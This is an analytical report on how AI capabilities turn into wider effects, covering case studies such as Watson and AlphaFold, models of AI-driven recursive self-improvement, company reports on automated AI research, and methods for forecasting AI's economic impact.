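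One accident can undo years of progress. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi project the following year.

### Watson

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon announced that it would apply the technology to medicine. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train a version that recommended treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began a separate project, which university auditors later found had cost $62 million. The hospital never used the system to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

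A quiz clue has one right answer, which the organisers know, whereas the right treatment for a cancer patient is often a matter of judgement, and the outcome may not be clear for years. Watson also pressed the buzzer on television only when its confidence was high enough, but a doctor has to recommend something to every patient.

Hospitals had no quick way to measure outcomes, so they measured how often Watson agreed with their own doctors. Agreement was 93% for breast cancer at a hospital in India but about 49% for colon cancer at one in South Korea. These rates do not measure whether Watson improved care, because agreement left the doctor's decision unchanged, and it would take a long study to learn who was right when they disagreed. Watson's advice also reflected the habits of one American hospital, which do not suit every country's drugs, budgets or patients.

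### Six conditions for spread

Six differences between these cases look important.

**The test resembles the use.** In CASP, teams predict protein shapes that no team has seen, which is what biologists want to know. Racing across a desert is very different from driving on city streets, and answering quiz questions is very different from working in a cancer clinic.

**Results are easy to check.** Forecasters can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days at no extra cost, while confirming a predicted crystal takes laboratory work.

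**Errors are tolerable.** A biologist who starts from a poor prediction loses some time. A missed tumour or a crash can kill.

**A channel for deployment exists.** ECMWF already delivered forecasts to national weather services, and biologists could download structures for free. Waymo had to obtain cars, depots and permits for each city.

Predicted structures helped research on many obscure proteins because a lack of structures had been the bottleneck. Something else was holding back drug development on those proteins.

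**The method carries over to new tasks.** AlphaFold works nearly as well on proteins unlike any in its training data, whereas in radiology, answering a new question usually requires a new model.

In the table, AlphaFold has two rows because the same system had different results in two uses.

| Case | Test resembles use | Cheap to check | Errors tolerable | Channel exists | Was the bottleneck | Carries over |
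|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold in basic biology | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold in drug development | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GNoME | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Radiology | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Driverless cars | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Watson in oncology | No | No | No | No | No | No |

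Counting the conditions would be a poor way to forecast, even though the two uses that spread fastest meet nearly all of them and Watson meets none. AlphaFold meets most of them in drug development but has had no measurable effect there so far, and driverless cars are spreading despite failing most of them.

The bottleneck condition may explain both exceptions, though this is a guess fitted to those same cases. Drivers account for a large part of the cost of a taxi ride, so investors were willing to spend billions of dollars over fifteen years to create the missing conditions by making cars safer, mapping roads in detail and getting permits. Nobody had the same reason to persist with a system whose advice matched what oncologists already thought. On this account, whether a technology spreads depends on whether its task is the bottleneck, and the other conditions determine how long it takes.

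### How far to trust the list

Six cases can't prove a rule, and a rule that fits all six is easy to find by chance. If three technologies spread and three stalled, a condition assigned to each by coin toss would match all six outcomes one time in 64 on average. Someone who considered 44 such conditions would have an even chance of finding at least one that matched. People who write about technology consider many possible explanations, usually without counting them.

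The entries in the table are also judgements made with hindsight, and "partly" is especially flexible. If radiologists had lost their jobs by 2021, it would have been easy to write that their images were already digital, that the benchmarks used real scans and that reading scans was the core of the work. The choice of cases adds another bias, because all six are famous and the list would leave out technologies that spread quietly or failed immediately.

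Cases that weren't used to draw up the conditions test them better. Mousa mentions one, the removal of harmful posts from social networks, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, it controls the channel completely, and no human workforce could read everything, so the conditions correctly predict rapid spread. Research mathematics fits too, since computers can check many of the proofs but few industries needed them. These are still weak tests, because both outcomes were already known. A strong test would mean filling in a row of the table before the outcome is known.

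### What a forecaster could have known on the day

Four of the conditions were largely visible when each milestone was announced. Anyone could see that the desert course had no traffic, that a quiz clue has one answer, that a missed cancer is serious, that weather services could distribute a new forecast, and that a chemist would have to make a predicted crystal to confirm it. The record of mammography software was already public in 2016, so the doubts about radiology did not depend on hindsight. The law on deployment was harder to foresee, because nobody in 2005 could have known which states would allow driverless cars.

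The other two conditions are easier to recognise afterwards. Protein experts expected AlphaFold to transform medicine, and it took years of data to suggest that a lack of structures was not the main obstacle in early drug research. Observers can tell at the time whether a method carries over only if the test includes unfamiliar material, as CASP did. IBM's quiz did not test how well Watson would handle medical records.

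A forecaster using only the four visible conditions would have correctly expected an early start for AlphaFold in basic biology and for weather forecasting, and a slow one for GNoME, radiology, driverless cars and Watson. The forecaster would probably have been wrong about drugs, the use with the most money at stake. The forecaster would also have been equally pessimistic about driverless cars and Watson, although driverless cars became a growing business and Watson ended in a sale. The four conditions help predict how soon people start to use a technology, but they are much less useful for predicting how large its effect becomes.

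Software engineering does well on these four conditions.

- The test partly resembles the use, since the main coding benchmarks draw on real projects but maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass.
- Automatic tests catch many errors within minutes, though not code that will be hard to maintain.
- Most errors are tolerable, because a company can restore the previous version of a website. The software in a pacemaker is different.
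- The channel could hardly be better. Code is already digital, a programmer can install a new tool in an afternoon, and in most fields nobody needs a licence to write software.

AI coding most resembles the table's row for AlphaFold in basic biology, so a forecaster would have expected programmers to take up AI quickly, as they did. The later effects may be similar too. AI raised the number of saved code changes far more than the number of releases, so writing code was apparently not the main bottleneck in producing software. Likewise, predicted protein structures have reached biologists' papers but not yet early drug research.

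The list also implies a prediction that is still open. If tolerance for errors matters as much as these cases suggest, AI should write most of the code for internal tools and prototypes years before it writes most of the code for aircraft controls or medical devices, even though the same models are available to all of these teams. If AI starts writing most of the code in all of these areas at about the same time, tolerance for errors does not belong on the list.

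## AI research as a route from narrow skill to wide effect

Improving a language model takes a lot of programming and mathematics, the two fields where AI is strongest. A system that excels at both could help build a successor that is better at other things, such as keeping track of a long project, operating office software or controlling a robot. Skills that have so far had little effect outside their own fields could then help AI overcome obstacles in many others.

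This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but two researchers at METR (2026) warn that people use the term for very different things. Some mean any case in which AI helps to improve AI, which is already common. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself without human help. Evidence that AI helps to improve AI is not evidence for either of the other two.

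### The loop and its condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop that comes down to four steps.

1. Researchers improve their algorithms, so that reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power. If it takes half as much, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.
2. With the better algorithms, they train a more capable model on the same chips.
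3. The new model does more of the research, so the company's total research effort rises.
4. The extra effort produces further improvements, although each tends to be harder to find than the last.

For the loop to sustain itself, a 1% gain must lead, through faster research, to at least a further 1%. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

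**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

The return to research already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If the product is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate without more people or chips. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress fades unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

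A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose each 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the company also keeps adding people and chips at the old rate, progress eventually runs about two and a half times as fast as it would have without the loop, or ten times as fast if each 1% gain leads to a further 0.9% instead.

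A loop above the threshold can later fall below it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that real systems usually hit limits long before accelerating growth becomes infinite. For instance, if code already uses a chip at half of its possible efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

### Chips, experiments and easy gains

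AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Even if an AI system proposes ten times as many experiments, researchers still need the chips to run them. If they spend half of each research cycle waiting for results, speeding up the other half can at most double the number of cycles. Better judgement might let researchers learn as much from fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

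Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of gains, however good its automated researchers were. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected the supply of chips to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

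Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

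METR gave six AI models a harder starting point, a version of the NanoGPT training program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 and that they made only small contributions. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low apples. If the comparison is right, research may speed up sharply when agents first arrive and then slow again once the easy gains are gone.

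### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from companies that sell the AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, notes that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from such surveys.

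Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking them to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is informative, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had erred. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

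In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

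The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Anthropic was much more cautious about the speed of research. Its April report on Mythos Preview, which Thomas Kwa of METR quotes, put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall progress. The gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic also uses doubling as a threshold in assessing risk, so it has some reason not to conclude that it has crossed it. The report also predates some of the rise in the index.

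OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI also reports that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

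Outsiders can check a small part of this because the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

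Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could produce research that experts would accept. They took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The original researchers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be strict judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the rejections fit Anthropic's account that AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it.

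### From eight times the code to faster research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies about researchers' output. He assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time to get the most research done. He also assumes, to begin with, that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest version,

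**researcher output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5**

If other work stays the same, eight times the code means 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output.

The rise in total output barely depends on how easily code can replace other work (the elasticity of substitution), although this elasticity matters a great deal elsewhere. If the elasticity is 0.5, other work is a bottleneck and researchers move their time towards it. Code can then rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which frees enough time to raise total output 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend more time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough, and total output rises 2.91-fold. The larger speed-up at the lower elasticity almost offsets the bottleneck because the rise in code happens to be close to 7.4-fold, the point at which the elasticity stops mattering.

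The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers' code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or write more code because it has become fun. Kwa thinks these effects are probably too small to bring the gain below two, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

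His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush argues that the real increase is closer to 2.5 times if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value.

Research as a whole also depends on computing power, so neither figure measures its speed-up. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which progress depends on labour and computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. The table applies both formulas to three views of the extra code, holding computing power constant.

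| View of the extra code | Rise in useful code | Rise in researcher output | Rise in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI's code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's example | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

All three are less than a doubling of the overall pace, so Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's statement can both be true. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers' output would have to rise about 3.5-fold for the pace to double, and Kwa thinks this could happen within a year or so.

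### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Judging from past models, gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Each new point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

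The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers had no gain in output at the start of that range and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll at the end, each point raised output by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

The average gain of 9% a point is below the 15% threshold, but much of the gain may have come late, so the recent rate may have been higher. By Kwa's account, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times by mid-2026. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would have reached the threshold over that stretch. The 9% could just as easily be too high, because the poll measured people's output and left out chips. With Greenblatt's rule, the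 average falls to about 5%.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year but list several others, which give very different thresholds when put into the same formula with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small scale) | 42% |
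| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest scale) | 18% |
| 3-fold (their main estimate) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, the highest estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% return would be enough. But the threshold is higher if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. It may well have been, because OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

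Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and two of them write in METR's note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures because benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

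### A sudden change or gradual automation

People who expect a feedback loop of AI improving AI to suddenly shorten the gap between narrow skill and wide effect think that automated research will soon contribute more than human research. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems working to improve AI. The forecast *AI 2027* relies on a similar loop. Anthropic argues that AI systems' lack of research judgement might not prevent this, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also expects an AI system that can do AI research to have skills that transfer to other sciences.

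The other side expects most of the value to come from AI gradually taking over ordinary work across the economy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main limits arise after a model's release. Genewein and colleagues take rapid self-improvement seriously, but one of their calculations can also support this side. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, so many more firms could afford what only the richest can do now. AI could spread this way without better models, at a speed that depends on how quickly firms find uses for the cheaper ones.

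Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at improving AI carries over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which speed up AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the economy. The feedback loop of AI improving AI could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, but barely affect hospitals or construction. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

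How long such a split lasts may depend on data. If AI can learn to run a department only from records of people and AI systems doing that job, firms must adopt it before it becomes good, and it will improve only as fast as they gradually automate. The split would be short if automated researchers invented a method that learns a new job from a few examples, as a person does. Nobody has shown that current systems can make a discovery of that kind, though the loop's arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

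Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips to ease the shortage that holds the loop back. This second loop works only if customers find AI worth buying, and local opposition can slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### What happens to the lag

If AI speeds up AI research, records of past technologies become a weaker guide, because AI could then change more in a year than a firm's procedures do. A forecaster who assumed a twenty-year lag, based on the electric motor, would predict AI's effects far too late in some industries.

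In other areas the lag would hardly change. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress speed, writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Elections would still follow constitutional timetables. Factories and power lines also take time to build, although capable robots could eventually speed up construction.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI would normally take 8 years to affect software design, 7 of them because the AI isn't good enough and 1 because of contracts and customers' habits. It would take 15 years to affect medicine, 3 because the AI isn't good enough and 12 because of trials and approval. If the loop removes the AI's share of both delays, the lags become 1 year and 12 years. The average lag falls from 11.5 years to 6.5, but the difference between the two industries grows from 7 years to 11, so a forecast that uses a single lag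 for the whole economy would be even less accurate than before.

Uncertainty about the loop also makes a single date misleading. If someone gives a 30% chance that the loop takes off and brings a large effect in 5 years, and a 70% chance that it doesn't and the effect takes 25 years, the average is 19 years, which matches neither outcome, and the standard deviation is about 9. Better measurements of the loop would reduce that uncertainty far more than another benchmark score, at least for industries where the AI is the main cause of delay. For a new drug, the length of the clinical trials would still matter more.

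## Methods for forecasting the step from capability to effect

Forecasters can try to improve on a single lag for the whole economy by starting with a benchmark and adding time for everything it leaves out. Others periodically try AI on their own work, multiply estimates of how much work AI will make cheaper, simulate an entire economy, or extend the trend in AI companies' revenue. These methods need different inputs and fail at different points, and some do not extend to economic effects.

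### Benchmarks plus gaps

The scenario *AI 2027* depends on when AI will take over the programming in AI research. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate that date in four steps, starting from a benchmark. They forecast when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

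1. They chose RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and estimated when AI would saturate it. People's median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system at the time scored about 0.6. They counted 1.5 as saturation, roughly what the best person on each task would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.
2. They listed what separates these tasks from real work at an AI company. For each difference they defined a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before.
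3. They estimated how many months AI would need to close each gap at the pace of progress in 2024.
4. A simulation added up the months and sped up progress as AI took over more of the research. It then subtracted the time by which companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

The table gives the median estimates in months. The last column combines the answers of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

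| Gap | What the AI must also manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
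| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many workers, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland estimates the time-horizon gap by extrapolating a trend. On his central guesses, an AI that saturates RE-Bench could do tasks of a little under three hours with 80% reliability, and the milestone requires about 90 hours, a difference of five doublings. At three months per doubling, closing the gap would take 15 months. Letting the doubling time vary raises the median to 18 months.

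Estimates of the feedback gap depend much more on judgement. RE-Bench lets an AI try many solutions and keep the one that scores best, which Lifland estimated was worth 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because removing that option covers only a small part of the difference between RE-Bench and work that is really hard to evaluate. He then multiplied by 10 to 50%, because AI would have picked up much of the skill while closing the earlier gaps. A chatbot combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, with a geometric midpoint of 6 months. Jurkovic had a little data from METR's tests, in which AI's performance on "messier" tasks trailed its performance on cleaner ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by 7 months for longer ones. His median estimate of 3 months is below both figures, partly because he also expected the earlier steps to have closed about half of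 the gap.

These inputs gave Lifland a median date of December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. A month later Lifland revised the simulation, mainly to allow for diminishing returns in software research, and his median moved to March 2030.

Almost none of the disagreement concerned the benchmark, the part of the forecast with the most data behind it. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* accepts the saturation date but forecasts a much longer gap between saturation and superhuman coding. It also warns that METR's task times come from competent people, while the target is the best engineer at a leading laboratory.

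The main criticism, in *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones on the list. One person replied there that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but accepted chess as a warning, since some people had once thought that playing it well would take general intelligence. Lifland and Jurkovic include a row for any other gaps, but nobody can estimate the size of a gap they haven't thought of, and the entries in that row range from 3 months to nearly 15.

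The method is also hard to apply outside programming. It measures every gap in months of AI progress, which is reasonable for a gap such as handling a large codebase. But better models don't shorten the time it takes to license a hospital or build a factory, so a forecaster estimating when AI will affect medicine would have to get such delays from another source and add them in calendar time.

### From listed gaps to measured uplift

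The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since changed its approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's newer model originally estimated this date from METR's time horizon. But nobody knows how long the horizon would need to be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and small differences in assumptions about how the trend would curve produced very different dates.

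The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

**months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))**

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed at 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

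The answer depends heavily on the first of these numbers. At an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range from METR's second trial with programmers, the wait is 33 months. At 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, it is 13 months. The threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds under four months. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still correct and the forecast is only five months too early. An exaggeration that grows as the tools become more impressive would distort the forecast more, because the gain would seem to double faster than it does.

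Uplift largely avoids the problem of unlisted gaps. If AI lacks a skill that programmers need, the speed-up is already smaller, whether or not anyone has identified the skill. But uplift is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. The dates also assume that development goes as fast as it technically can, with no deliberate slowdown. And the model still stops at programming, so forecasting GDP requires further steps.

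### Repeated trials on real work

The Epoch AI writer who rejected Claude's draft article in February 2026 did so as part of a small experiment. The writer chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it, and recorded what went wrong. The writer then gave each task a probability of success and a date. To succeed, the AI had to produce output the writer would use on the first try, though it could get two rounds of comments on the article.

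| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | A working page with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | Copied the main text to one of them but failed on footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

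Only the first date is based on a measured trend. METR's time horizon was around six hours at the time, and at two doublings a year it would reach about a day by December. The website would take a person who knew the model several days. In its November update, METR put the best systems at about a working week, so progress on that kind of task was faster than assumed, and the 10% now looks low.

For the article, the writer fell back on judgement and incentives. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs at around $70,000. Software engineers' total pay is therefore roughly nine times that of writers, which gives AI companies more reason to work on code. Good writing is also harder to score, so it is harder to train AI to produce it. The writer finds the article easier than the website but expects AI to manage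 the article later than the website.

An AI that could do all three tasks would still not have taken over the job. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by thinking up questions in advance. Once AI writes better questions than they do, the hard part becomes understanding those questions well enough to ask a good follow-up during the interview. People often don't notice such a bottleneck until they reach it. The writer therefore thinks that a forecast based on when AI will master one activity will probably date the automation of the whole job too early. The writer expects the work to look much the same for a year or two, then AI to do large parts of it between 2027 and 2029, with several more years before AI takes over the whole job.

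Critics found the same difficulty in benchmarks plus gaps, but a repeated trial can at least detect it. The worker can repeat the old tasks every six months to measure how far AI has come, and list the tasks that now fill the day to see where the work has gone. A gain on the old tasks with no change in the hours worked would mean that the bottleneck has moved.

Three tasks judged by one person aren't enough evidence to estimate AI's effect on an occupation, let alone an economy. Someone more skilled with AI tools might have got better results from the same models. The writer suggests that lawyers, economists and others run the same test on their own jobs. Even if thousands took part, they would probably be people who like trying new software, and their colleagues would adopt AI more slowly.

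### One formula, two very different answers

Economists' standard method uses no benchmark at all. By Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in some activities raises the productivity of the whole economy by

**share of the economy affected × average cost saving**

Under Hulten's theorem, if bookkeeping made up 5% of all costs and became 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by 1%. The theorem leaves out any further benefit from moving workers and money around afterwards, which is negligible if the change is small and the economy already uses its resources well.

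*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of this theorem to the tasks that AI can help with. The formula has four inputs, and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with different values. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
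|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

The two calculations are

**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066**

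**0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068**

or 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but all the differences point the same way, so they multiply to ten. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP, 0.9 to 1.6% over the decade, is higher than his productivity figure because cheaper production also attracts investment.

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which finds 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom. These percentages are not shares of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Both exposure estimates appeared in 2023 and describe much the same technology. They differ more because of how exposure is defined than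 because of how good AI is assumed to be. This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about its pace of progress.

The second input is the easiest to update. A study of computer vision found that at current costs, AI was worth adopting for 23% of the tasks it could do, and Acemoglu uses that figure directly. Aghion and Bunel assume costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls even faster, at least fourfold a year, though firms also pay to connect the system to their own data and procedures. With a share of 80% and his other inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's estimated gain would rise from 0.66% to 2.3%, which is still small.

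Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging two experiments, one in which analysts gained 40% and one in which customer-service staff gained 14% in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel use the customer-service staff's longer-run gain of about 25% and add a study in which programmers gained 56%, which brings the average to 40%. Acemoglu left out the programmers because that experiment tested one very narrow task. All three experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. The tools have improved since, but METR's trials and the software firms' records show that time saved on one task does not automatically become output.

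When Aghion and Bunel take the lowest and highest plausible value for every input, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also compare AI with past technology booms. Europe's productivity grew by 3.1% a year during the electricity boom, compared with 1.4–1.8% in the years around it, and US productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year as computers spread. If AI matches one of these booms, growth should increase by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The comparison is a useful check on the size of an effect, but it assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and computers. Aghion and Bunel date the AI boom by adding electricity's delay of about thirty years to the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so a later starting point would give a later boom.

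Korinek and colleagues use a richer model with similar inputs. The calculator reduces each of their three scenarios to a single multiplication covering the six years to 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks affected × spread of use × saving × labour share | Productivity gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
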